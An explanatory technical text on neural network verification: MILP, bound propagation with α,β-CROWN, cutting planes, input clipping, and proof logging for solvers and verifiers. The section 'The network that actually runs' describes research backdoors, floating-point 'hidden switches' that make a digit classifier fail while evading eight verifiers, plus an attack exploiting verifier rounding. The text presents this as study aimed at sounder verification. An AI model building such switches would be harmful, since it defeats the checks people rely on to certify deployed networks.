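"Provable bound" means that training minimised a guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case error. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with 546 unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long to verify as the one with 121. The network with 500 ReLUs was the slowest, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 16 per cent of the images.

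With K binary variables, a solver may have to solve up to 2ᴷ linear programs. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so an exponential worst case is probably unavoidable. In practice, the solver often needs to solve very few. The 121 unstable neurons of the small convolutional network allow about 10³⁶ combinations, but the search solved an average of 1.9 linear programs per image and usually none. The residual network was also fast to verify because its bounds settled most images without any splitting.

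Liao and colleagues timed how long it took to compute bounds for the third-layer neurons of a network with 500 ReLUs in five layers. They used one image and varied how many earlier neurons had binary variables. The computation took 2.6 seconds with none, 16 with three, 17 with nine, 42 with 20 and 70 with 23.

A larger region makes more neurons unstable. In the small convolutional network, which its developers had trained to withstand changes of 0.1, the number of unstable neurons rises sharply once ε passes 0.102. Liao and colleagues note that when a claim covers all possible inputs, almost every ReLU is unstable.

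Changing the network can make it easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80 per cent of first-layer weights and 25 per cent of second-layer weights to zero in the network with 500 ReLUs. The average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent. But a proof about the altered network doesn't apply to the original.

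### Where MILP is used today

Giving the whole network to a MILP solver is now practical mainly for small networks, and not for all of those. Liao and colleagues tried it on their 500-ReLU network with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image. The solver took 6,100 seconds on average and proved 40 per cent of the images robust. Attacks had shown that at most 90 per cent could be robust, so about half remained undecided.

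The fastest verifiers compute most of their bounds by bound propagation, which carries simple linear bounds through the network layer by layer and runs well on graphics processors. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared a method of this kind with Gurobi on the linear programs that arise during a search. Even when stopped after ten steps, Gurobi was over 880 times slower, with similar accuracy.

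These verifiers still use MILP for particular tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the 13 programs that entered the competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses MILP for smaller networks and gives the solver tight bounds from its own faster method. The runner-up, vibecheck, combines MILP with several other techniques. Bright, another entrant, can pass part of the input region to a MILP solver under certain conditions.

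The best time to call the solver depends on the network. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) calls it at the start on very small networks if quicker bounds fail. On harder networks, it waits until splitting has left no undecided ReLUs. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies images in which an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. It uses MILP only when it can't split a region further and its bounds still don't settle the claim. The solver was needed in 206 of 2,799 successful proofs.

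MILP can also verify several images together. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extends MIPVerify's encoding to small groups of images that activate similar neurons. The method merges the images' regions partway through the network and verifies the rest of the network once for the whole group. If this fails, it removes the image that may not be robust and checks it separately. This was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying the images one by one. Grouping images that are too different slows verification because it makes more neurons unstable.

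*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) formalizes another option, which is to treat only some of the unstable neurons exactly and relax the rest. Like any relaxation, this cannot prove a false claim.

Liao and colleagues choose these neurons by solving the relaxation once and checking where its departure from the true ReLU affects the result. In the network f, the relaxed solution gives the first neuron an output of 0.75 instead of 0.5, while the second neuron's output is correct. Their score therefore selects the first neuron, and making only that neuron exact lowers the bound from 0.75 to 0.5.

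The program first runs α,β-CROWN for up to 10 or 30 seconds, depending on the network. For images still undecided, it solves a small MILP for each neuron it needs to bound. On the 500-ReLU network, this left 13 per cent of the images undecided after an average of 46 seconds, compared with 50 per cent when α,β-CROWN ran alone for up to 2,000 seconds. On a convolutional network with 16,634 ReLUs, the undecided share fell from 20 to 11 per cent, averaging 417 seconds per image.

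## Bound propagation and splitting on neurons

The fastest verifiers use bound propagation in place of most linear programs. It takes about as long as computing the network's gradient once, and a graphics processor (GPU) can run it on thousands of parts of the search at the same time.

### From intervals to lines

The simplest kind of bound propagation is interval arithmetic. For the network from the previous section,

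f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1,

it gives an upper bound of 1, although the true maximum is 0.5.

CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, write them as follows for a neuron whose input z lies between l and u:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

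The upper line is the top edge of the triangle that a MILP solver's relaxation allows. The lower line passes through the origin with an adjustable slope α.

CROWN finds an upper bound on the output by working backwards from the last layer. It replaces each neuron in that layer with its upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. Each line depends on the neuron's input, which is a weighted sum of the layer before, so CROWN substitutes that sum and repeats the process until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function that is never below the network's output in the region. Over a box, this function reaches its maximum when each input is at its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and at its lower limit otherwise. For a lower bound, CROWN swaps the upper and lower lines.

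Working backwards allows terms to cancel. In the two-neuron example from Bunel and colleagues, the output was

y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −2 and 2.

Interval arithmetic gives only y ≥ −8, so we had to split the region to prove that y is always above −5. With linear bounds, we can prove this without a split. Each ReLU is at most half its input plus 2, and the two inputs are negatives of each other, so the half-input terms cancel. This gives y ≥ −4, which is the true minimum.

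The lines require values of l and u for every hidden neuron. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that running the same backward procedure on each hidden neuron, as if it were the output, gives the tightest values.

### Adjusting the lower slope

In f, the first neuron has a positive weight, so its upper line (x + 1)/2 applies. The second has a weight of −2, so its lower line α(x − 0.5) applies. Together they give

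f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 1 at x = 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 0.25, x cancels and the bound is 0.75. With α = 1, the bound is 3. All three bounds are valid, so a program can improve α by gradient steps and stop at any point without invalidating the proof, a method called α-CROWN.

No value of α gives a bound below 0.75, which is also the optimum of the relaxed linear program for f. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 result by Salman and colleagues that explains why. When the input region is a box, CROWN's lines give essentially the best bound possible for any method that relaxes each neuron separately. A tighter bound requires either splitting a neuron or using a fact about several neurons at once.

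### Multipliers for the splits

Suppose we split f on the sign of x. Where x is zero or less, both neurons are off and f is 0. Where x is zero or more, the first neuron outputs x, so

f(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + α

With α = 0.5, x cancels again and the bound is 0.5. The bounds on both halves are below 0.6, which proves that f never exceeds 0.6.

In this network, splitting the first neuron also halves the input range. A split deeper in a network puts a condition on a hidden value but leaves the box of inputs unchanged. Bound propagation originally couldn't use such conditions, so verifiers either ignored them or passed them to a linear programming solver. Wang and colleagues incorporated them into bound propagation by giving each split a multiplier, β.

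Suppose the backward pass has produced the upper bound 2y − x, where x and y are inputs between −1 and 1, and a split requires x − y ≥ 0. Over the whole box, 2y − x can be as high as 3. If β is zero or more, adding β(x − y) cannot lower the expression in this part of the search, so the result is still an upper bound. With β = 1, the bound becomes 2y − x + x − y = y, which is at most 1, the true maximum under the condition. As with α, every permitted value of β gives a valid bound, and the program optimises both together.

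The multipliers can also be used to detect impossible combinations of splits. In f, the first neuron is off only if x ≤ 0, and the second is on only if x ≥ 0.5. If a search combines these two splits, f becomes 1 − 2x, which can reach 3 over the original range. With a multiplier of 10 on the first condition and 12 on the second, the bound falls to −5, and larger multipliers can lower it without limit. This shows that no input produces the combination, so the search can discard it.

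According to Wang and colleagues, the optimised bound equals the bound from a linear program with the same splits. On a common set of CIFAR-10 problems, their verifier was up to 1,000 times faster than searches that use linear programming. It can produce tighter bounds than those linear programs if it also optimises l and u for the hidden neurons. But Zhou and colleagues note that this usually takes too much computation, because hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. Most verifiers compute l and u once and reuse them throughout the search.

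### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that holds for every real input but not for everything the relaxation allows. In f, call the two neurons' outputs h₁ and h₂. The difference h₁ − h₂ never exceeds 0.5, because beyond x = 0.5 both outputs rise at the same rate. The relaxed solution has h₁ = 0.75 and h₂ = 0, which breaks this rule. Adding the rule as a constraint gives

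h₁ − 2h₂ = (h₁ − h₂) − h₂ ≤ 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

This is the exact maximum, and we didn't have to split anything.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, the first bound propagation method that accepts any such constraint. It takes its cuts from a MILP solver, which generates them routinely. The resulting bounds are valid as long as the cuts are valid.

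BICCOS, a method from 2024, derives cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has already proved the claim for all inputs that turn neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off. Any counterexample must then have neuron 3 off or neuron 7 on. In the MILP's on-off variables, this is the cut a₃ ≤ a₇. It can tighten bounds elsewhere in the search, even where neither neuron has been split. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses a related idea from SAT solvers. It learns logical clauses from conflicts and combines them with bounds on the network, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

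### The full search

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these methods. It usually begins with a projected gradient descent attack, which searches for a counterexample. If the attack fails, the verifier computes bounds for the whole region without splitting. If these bounds don't settle the claim, it starts branch and bound.

In each round, the program takes a batch of undecided parts from its queue and chooses a neuron or an input to split in each. It then bounds all the halves in parallel on a GPU, discards those where the bounds prove the claim, and puts the rest back in the queue. It can also search the smaller parts for counterexamples, which may be easier to find there. The search ends when the queue is empty, when the program finds a counterexample, or when time runs out and the answer is "unknown". Li and colleagues report that one GPU can process tens of thousands of parts at once.

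Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them, as in the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five. The simplest rule is to halve the widest range. A rule that usually works better scores each input by multiplying its range's width by the absolute value of its coefficient in the linear bound, then splits the input with the highest score. If the bound is 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the ranges are 0.2 and 1 wide, the scores are 0.6 and 0.5, so the program splits x₁ even though its range is narrower.

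Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, so verifiers split on neurons instead of inputs. The choice of neuron can greatly affect how many parts the search has to examine, but not whether a proof is valid. A widely used rule called BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching takes the few neurons that BaBSR ranks highest, computes actual bounds for each and picks the best.

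### Verifiers and rule-list search compared

The loop closely resembles CORELS, the search for optimal rule lists, but the two differ in what they branch on and when they can stop:

| | Rule-list search | Network verifier |
|---|---|---|
| A branch fixes | The next condition in the list | One neuron as on or off, or half of an input's range |
| The bound comes from | Errors and rules that every extension must include | The maximum of a linear function that lies above the output |
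| Extra computation per part | Doesn't change the bound | Can tighten the bound, by improving α and β |
| The search discards a part when | Its bound is no better than the incumbent | Its bound is no higher than the threshold |
| The search can stop early when | Never, if it has to prove optimality | It finds one counterexample |

The verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, so if a claim is false, searching a part that contains one first can save most of the work. Proving a true claim requires ruling out every part, whatever the order. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, use the number of splits so far and how badly the bound fails to estimate which parts are most likely to contain a counterexample.

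In one example, the claim holds if a certain value is never negative. The first split produces two halves, with lower bounds of −1.8 and −2 on this value. A search that takes parts in order of arrival splits the −1.8 half first. The program Oliva starts with the −2 half and finds a counterexample there, which saves two bound computations. On 690 problems with five networks, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing methods on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10, with the largest gains on false claims.

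To find how close the output can get to the threshold, a verifier needs an incumbent, which is the best input found so far. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) searches for one with a nonlinear solver that represents each ReLU exactly, so every solution is a real input with its real output. This gives a bound from one side, and β-CROWN gives a bound from the other. The search stops when the two bounds are within a chosen distance ε or when either one settles the claim. The program also uses the pattern of neurons that the incumbent turns on and off to choose the next neuron to split. The nonlinear solver can get stuck at a suboptimal solution, so only β-CROWN's bounds can prove that no worse input exists.

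### Clipping the input region

In Clip-and-Verify, Zhou and colleagues use what each split implies about the network's inputs to update l and u during the search. If a split requires a hidden neuron's input to be positive, CROWN's upper bound on that input must be positive too. This bound is a linear function of the network's inputs, so the split rules out the part of the input region where the bound is zero or negative.

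Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1, and a split requires x + y ≥ 1. Neither can be negative, because the other is at most 1, so both must lie between 0 and 1. Shrinking the box like this is called relaxed clipping. The program then evaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden neurons over the smaller box. For one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per part, compared with about 10 seconds for recomputing the bounds from scratch.

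Another neuron receives x + 2y − 0.5. Over the original box, its input lies between −3.5 and 2.5. Relaxed clipping raises the lower limit to −0.5, but the neuron is still unstable. However, x + 2y is the sum of x + y, which is at least 1, and y, which is at least 0, so the neuron's input is at least 0.5 and the neuron is always on. Complete clipping finds such limits by using the condition itself instead of the smaller box. It optimises a single multiplier exactly by sorting when there is one condition, and adjusts the multipliers one at a time when there are several.

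When the search splits inputs, it can also use the bound on the output to shrink the region it still has to check, which is called clipping. With α = 0, the bound on f is (x + 1)/2, which proves that f stays below 0.6 only for x below 0.2. On the remaining range, from 0.2 to 1, the first neuron is always on, and α = 0.5 gives the bound 0.5, which proves the rest of the claim without a split.

On the ACAS Xu problems, complete clipping reduced the number of parts from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. On lsnc, a set of control problems, it reduced the number of parts by 96 per cent but the time by only about a quarter. On a third set, nn4sys, it halved the number of parts but took 2,846 seconds instead of 1,581, because the extra work on each part outweighed the saving. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three.

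The hardest test was to prove the stability of a neural network controller for a simulated quadrotor over a large range of states. α,β-CROWN didn't finish within three days without clipping or with relaxed clipping. With complete clipping, it finished in 29 hours after examining almost 1.5 billion parts.

For image classifiers, the table shows the percentage of images that each method proved robust when every pixel could change by up to ε. The last column gives the percentage that attacks failed to break, which is the most that any verifier could prove.

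| Network | ε | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 0.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 2/255 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 2/255 | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |

Cutting planes account for most of the gain on these networks, while clipping mainly saves time. On CNN-B-Adv, with a limit of 200 seconds per image, clipping reduced the average time of a successful proof from 10.8 to 7.7 seconds, but 13.5 per cent of the images remained undecided. On larger networks, with a limit of 100 seconds, clipping had more effect on the share of images proved, raising it from 60.5 to 65.5 per cent on CIFAR-100 (upper limit 84 per cent) and from 69 to 72 per cent on Tiny ImageNet (upper limit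 78.5 per cent).

### When the region is a ball

In a box, each input can vary independently of the others. Researchers also study attackers who can change the image as a whole only by a limited amount. The region is then a ball containing every image within Euclidean distance ρ of the original.

Ordinary bound propagation handles this poorly because it chooses its lines for a box that contains the ball. With n inputs, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs.

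Suppose the inputs to ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) lie in the disc of radius 1 around the origin. Each ReLU is at most half its input plus 0.5, so the sum is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, which reaches 1.71 on the disc. But each ReLU equals half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and |x₁| + |x₂| is at most 1.41 on the disc, so the constant can be 0.71 instead of 1. This lowers the bound to 1.41, which is the true maximum.

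Semidefinite programming can account for such relations between neurons by optimising over a matrix with an entry for each pair of neurons. Computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, so the method is impractical above about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN uses semidefinite programming only to derive a formula for the constant, as in the example. This adds one adjustable number per layer, and the rest works as in α-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues prove that for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, the constant is the best possible for the given slopes and can be up to √n times tighter.

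On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and ρ = 8/255, SDP-CROWN proved 63.5 per cent of 200 images robust, taking 73 seconds on average. At most 72.5 per cent could be robust, since attacks succeeded on the rest. BICCOS proved 6 per cent in 282 seconds. A much simpler method proved 47.5 per cent in about a second. It uses a Lipschitz bound, which limits how far the output can move when the input changes, and calculates it by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance.

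The simple method did so well because the researchers had retrained all their networks to keep this limit small. SDP-CROWN did not always prove the most. On a small MNIST network with ρ = 1, it proved 32.5 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for GCP-CROWN and 53 per cent for a full semidefinite program that took about 20 minutes per image.

SDP-CROWN loses much of its advantage on networks without this special training. When a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, a ball becomes a stretched and tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses it in another ellipsoid that isn't tilted, which may be much larger. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape and also optimises the slopes of the lines freely. Finding the best bound for this shape would again require a large semidefinite program, so the method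 replaces the program's main constraint with a stricter one that takes much less computation to check. The bound is still valid but not always the tightest.

The table shows the percentage of images proved robust on networks without special training. The methods that used branch and bound, including BICCOS, had 150 seconds per image.

| Network | ρ | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with branch and bound | Upper limit |
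|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

The simple Lipschitz method proved nothing on any of these five networks. Without branch and bound, the new method took between 4 and 25 seconds per image on average.

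### Nonlinearities other than ReLU

Bound propagation works for any operation that we can enclose between linear functions. For a sine curve between 0 and π, for example, a straight line between two points on the curve gives a lower bound, and a tangent gives an upper bound. Transformers also multiply activations by each other, and these products have linear bounds too. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, then xy is at least x + y − 1 and at least −x − y − 1.

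Splitting is less effective here than for ReLUs. At x = y = 0, both lower bounds on xy are −1, while the true value is 0. If we split the range of x at zero, the largest gap falls from 1 to 0.5. Further splits keep reducing the gap but never make the product linear, whereas a single split at zero makes a ReLU linear on each side. A smooth curve also has no natural place to split, so the verifier has to choose where to split as well as which neuron to split. α,β-CROWN does this with a method called GenBaB.

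Zhou and colleagues tested this kind of splitting on a small vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters. Clipping raised the share of properties that α,β-CROWN proved from 59 to 61 per cent and cut the average time from 22 seconds to 11. Attacks had not found a counterexample to any of the properties, so the other 39 per cent remained undecided.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) apply the same approach to a network that controls a physical system over several time steps. They enclose the system's equations of motion between linear functions and connect them to the network, so one backward pass covers both. Their program, CLIPPER, can then split either a neuron in the controller or the range of a physical quantity at a particular time step.

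## Whether the solver's answer can be trusted

Every certificate described so far depends on a program having worked correctly. When CORELS reports that its queue is empty, or a verifier reports that it has ruled out a whole region, the reader has to trust the report. A mistake in the code or the arithmetic can make it false.

### Bugs and rounding

A bug can make a search skip a branch or apply a bound where it doesn't hold. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025) cites numerous reports of solvers that returned invalid solutions or wrongly claimed optimality. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 network verification competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, a newcomer, gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug, and α,β-CROWN gave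 one.

Rounding can make a solver's answer wrong even if its code is correct. In the usual double-precision format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. A program that lists every tree with an objective of at most 0.3 could therefore omit a tree whose errors add 0.1 to the objective and whose leaves add 0.2.

Some answers are easy to check. If a verifier returns a counterexample, anyone can run the network on it, and if a tree learner returns a tree with 12 errors, anyone can count them. But "optimal" is a claim about every tree and "verified" is a claim about every input, so checking a single tree or input can't confirm either.

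Some instances of hard optimisation problems probably have no short, quickly checkable proof of optimality. *CASP* (2026) includes a proof that if every instance of such a problem had one, the complexity class coNP would be contained in NP, which few computer scientists believe. Many instances do have short proofs, but in the worst case a proof may be about as long as the solver's search.

The competition's organisers don't know the right answer to most problems either, so they can catch a false "verified" only if another program finds a counterexample. Two sets of problems help with this. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, and SAT ReLU encodes 100 logical formulas with known answers as networks.

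### How proof logging works

One could prove that the solver's code is correct, but solvers with such proofs are usually slower. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls such a proof close to infeasible for a mature network verifier. Proof logging checks each answer instead. The solver writes every deduction to a file, and a much smaller program, the checker, replays the file. If a bug has led the solver to a false conclusion, some step in the file won't follow from the earlier ones, and the checker will reject it. The main tracks of the annual competition for SAT solvers have required such logs for several years.

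VeriPB is a proof format and checker for optimisation problems with yes-or-no variables. Each line of a proof is a linear inequality with whole-number coefficients, so checking it requires no rounding.

Suppose a lender wants the smallest set of rules that flags three known defaulters. Rules A and B flag the first person, B and C the second, and A and C the third. Let a, b and c be 1 if the set includes the rule and 0 if not. The solver has to minimise a + b + c subject to

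a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1

The log could then read:

1. Here is a solution: a = 1, b = 1, c = 0. The checker confirms that it satisfies all three constraints and adds a + b + c ≤ 1, which any better solution would have to satisfy.
2. Adding the three constraints gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≥ 3.
3. Dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≥ 1.5. The left side is a whole number, so a + b + c ≥ 2.
4. Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other, so no better solution exists.

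However the solver found these steps, the checker only needs to apply a few rules correctly, such as adding two inequalities or dividing one and rounding up.

The same rules can justify discarding a branch. In an example from Vandesande and colleagues, the cost is 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 5x₃ + 6x₄ and the incumbent costs 7. The solver is exploring the branch where y₁ and y₂ are both 1. It has found that y₁ = 1 forces x₁ or x₂ to be 1, which costs at least 3, and that y₂ = 1 forces x₃ or x₄ to be 1, which costs at least 5. Everything in this branch therefore costs at least 8. The solver logs the two findings as

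(1 − y₁) + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1

(1 − y₂) + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1

It multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 5, then adds them. A better solution must have an objective value of at most 6, and combining this bound with the sum gives 3(1 − y₁) + 5(1 − y₂) ≥ 2. At least one of y₁ and y₂ must therefore be 0, so the solver can leave the branch.

### False claims of optimality

*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) adds proof logging to a type of solver that alternates between two steps. One step finds constraints that every solution must satisfy, and the other finds a way to satisfy the constraints collected so far with the lowest objective value. That value is a lower bound for the whole problem. Most solvers of this type use a commercial integer programming solver for the second step, and if it wrongly reports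 a result as optimal, the bound can be false.

In tests on 1,786 benchmark problems, proof logging showed that Gurobi, a commercial solver, had wrongly claimed optimality nine times on four of the problems. It also exposed four wrong results from Exact SCIP. That solver uses exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors, so its wrong results look more like bugs. Such errors are rare, but without the logs they could easily have gone unnoticed.

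Exact arithmetic is also slower. With Exact SCIP, the method solved 762 problems within an hour each, compared with 913 for ordinary SCIP and 951 for Gurobi. The best version with proof logging used Gurobi for most of the solving and called a slower, proof-producing solver only to confirm the final answer. It solved 741 problems, or 746 with logging switched off.

Vandesande and colleagues did the same for MaxCDCL, a leading branch-and-bound solver for MaxSAT. In both studies, writing the proof usually took little extra time, but checking it took much longer than solving the problem:

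| | Hitting-set solver | MaxCDCL |
|---|---|---|
| Median extra time for logging | 10.7% | 19% |
| Extra time for the slowest tenth of problems | At least 100% | Over 360% |
| Median checking time, compared with solving | 5.9 times | 43 times |
| Proofs checked within ten hours | 712 of 741 | 485 of 695 |

Vandesande and colleagues consider their checking times too long for practical use. They expect improvements from a faster checker, now in development, and from tools that trim unnecessary steps from proofs.

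### Trees and rule lists without logs

No learner of optimal trees or rule lists appears to write a log that an outsider can replay. CORELS, GOSDT, ConTree and similar programs return a model and a claim that it is optimal. When He found that Quant-BnB and ConTree disagreed, he had to search the source code for the fault. With logs, a checker could have rejected the false claim.

*An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (Tu and Fan, 2026) comes closest to providing a checkable certificate. It divides a tree into overlapping pieces, each containing two neighbouring bottom leaves and all the splits above them. A linear program chooses the contents of each piece and makes neighbouring pieces agree on the splits they share. The program's optimum always corresponds to a real tree, whereas the usual relaxation's optimum may not.

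Solving a linear program also produces dual values, which prove a lower bound on the objective. Here, each piece has its own dual value, and the shared splits have further dual values that cancel out when neighbouring pieces agree. If every possible way of filling each piece adds at least the sum of that piece's dual values to the objective, no tree can have an objective value below the total. An outsider could check this case by case. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 4 million cases at depth three but 160 billion at depth five.

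In their experiments, Tu and Fan recalculated the objective of every returned tree separately but relied on their program's own lower bounds. They accepted a gap of up to 10⁻⁷ between the two. Without a penalty for splits, this tolerance is harmless, because misclassifying one example in their largest dataset changes the objective by more than ten times that amount. Their checks would still not detect a bug or rounding error in the lower bound.

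Tree learners could probably produce full proof logs. Many of them use dynamic programming, and Dold, Helmert and colleagues note in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) that researchers have already applied VeriPB to dynamic programming. Rule lists have a more direct route, because Yu and colleagues encoded rule-list learning as a MaxSAT problem. A MaxSAT solver that logs its proofs could therefore certify the result, at least on small datasets.

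Such a log would prove a claim about the encoded problem, which may not match the original one. For example, a log for the earlier two-neuron program with the invalid bound u = 0.4 would pass every check, even though the maximum it proves is wrong for the original problem.

*RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. Its checker takes two mixed-integer programs and a certificate, and confirms with exact arithmetic that any solution of either program converts into a solution of the other that is at least as good, so the two have the same optimum. RPX accepted AI-written reformulations of all 240 problems in a standard benchmark, with a median checking time of 0.3 seconds, and rejected all 12,544 deliberately invalid certificates. Someone still has to make sure the original program expresses the intended question.

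### The network that actually runs

The proofs about networks in earlier sections assume exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the precision and the order of the additions. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0. The answer is 1 in double precision, or in single precision if the computer does the subtraction first.

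Szász and colleagues used sums like this as hidden switches. They gave a digit classifier an extra neuron that computes such a sum, and wired it so that an unexpected result changes the network's predictions. The classifier was 98.11 per cent accurate with the switch off and 0.11 per cent accurate with it on. In one version, the switch depended on the order of the additions. That version, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, worked normally on batches of ten images but failed when it received the same images one at a time.

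The researchers tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, on 100 images. All eight missed the switch that detects precision and the hardest of the three that detect order. None of the environments the researchers tried triggered the second of these switches, but a permissible order of additions would.

Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the deployed network still rounds. Zombori and colleagues published a different attack in 2021, which exploited rounding errors in the verifier's own optimiser. It fooled MIPVerify and two other verifiers, but not β-CROWN in double precision.

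These networks were deliberately sabotaged, whereas in an ordinary network rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly, so it should matter mainly when a proof has almost no margin. A verifier's proof can apply to the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations. This is much harder when the order varies from run to run, as it often does on parallel hardware. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. They also mention an alternative, fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error. Others are working on proofs for floating-point computation, as in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

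### Proofs from network verifiers

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce a proof when it verifies a claim. The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's splits, and each branch ends with multipliers that turn the linear constraints into a contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) shows what such a proof contains. We want to prove that f is always below 0.6, so we assume that h₁ − 2h₂ ≥ 0.6, where h₁ and h₂ are the neurons' outputs, and split on the first neuron:

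- If it is off, h₁ = 0. Adding twice the constraint h₂ ≥ 0 to the assumption gives 0 ≥ 0.6.
- If it is on, h₁ = x. Adding h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x − 0.5 gives 2h₂ ≥ x − 0.5, so h₁ − 2h₂ is at most 0.5, and the assumption becomes 0.5 ≥ 0.6.

A checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every case and that the sums are right.

The checker must also be reliable. Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so it can make rounding errors too. Researchers have therefore written a separate checker in Imandra, a language that allows exact arithmetic and proofs about the program itself. According to *PICID* (2025), only one checker for neural network proofs has been formally verified. That checker doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it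 to small networks.

PICID is a verifier built on Marabou. It writes its proofs in Alethe, a format that existing checkers for other kinds of solver can read, and over 99 per cent of its proofs passed checking.

Proof production also slows the verifier, because the proofs take up a lot of memory and the verifier has to switch off any optimisation that the proof format can't express (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary proof steps, which made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent.

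The competition doesn't yet require proofs for "verified" answers, although Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. Proofs would be especially useful for programs like vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Vibecheck had no incorrect results in the main track, but proofs would let people check its "verified" answers without having to trust its code.

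### Counterexamples near the boundary

Even a counterexample can be hard to judge if its output is very close to the limit. Suppose the maximum of f is 0.5 and the claim is that f stays below 0.50005. The claim is true, and one program proves it. Another program returns x = 0.5, where the output is 0.5, as a counterexample. If the judges allow an error of 0.0001, this input counts as a violation, so both answers count as correct even though they contradict each other.

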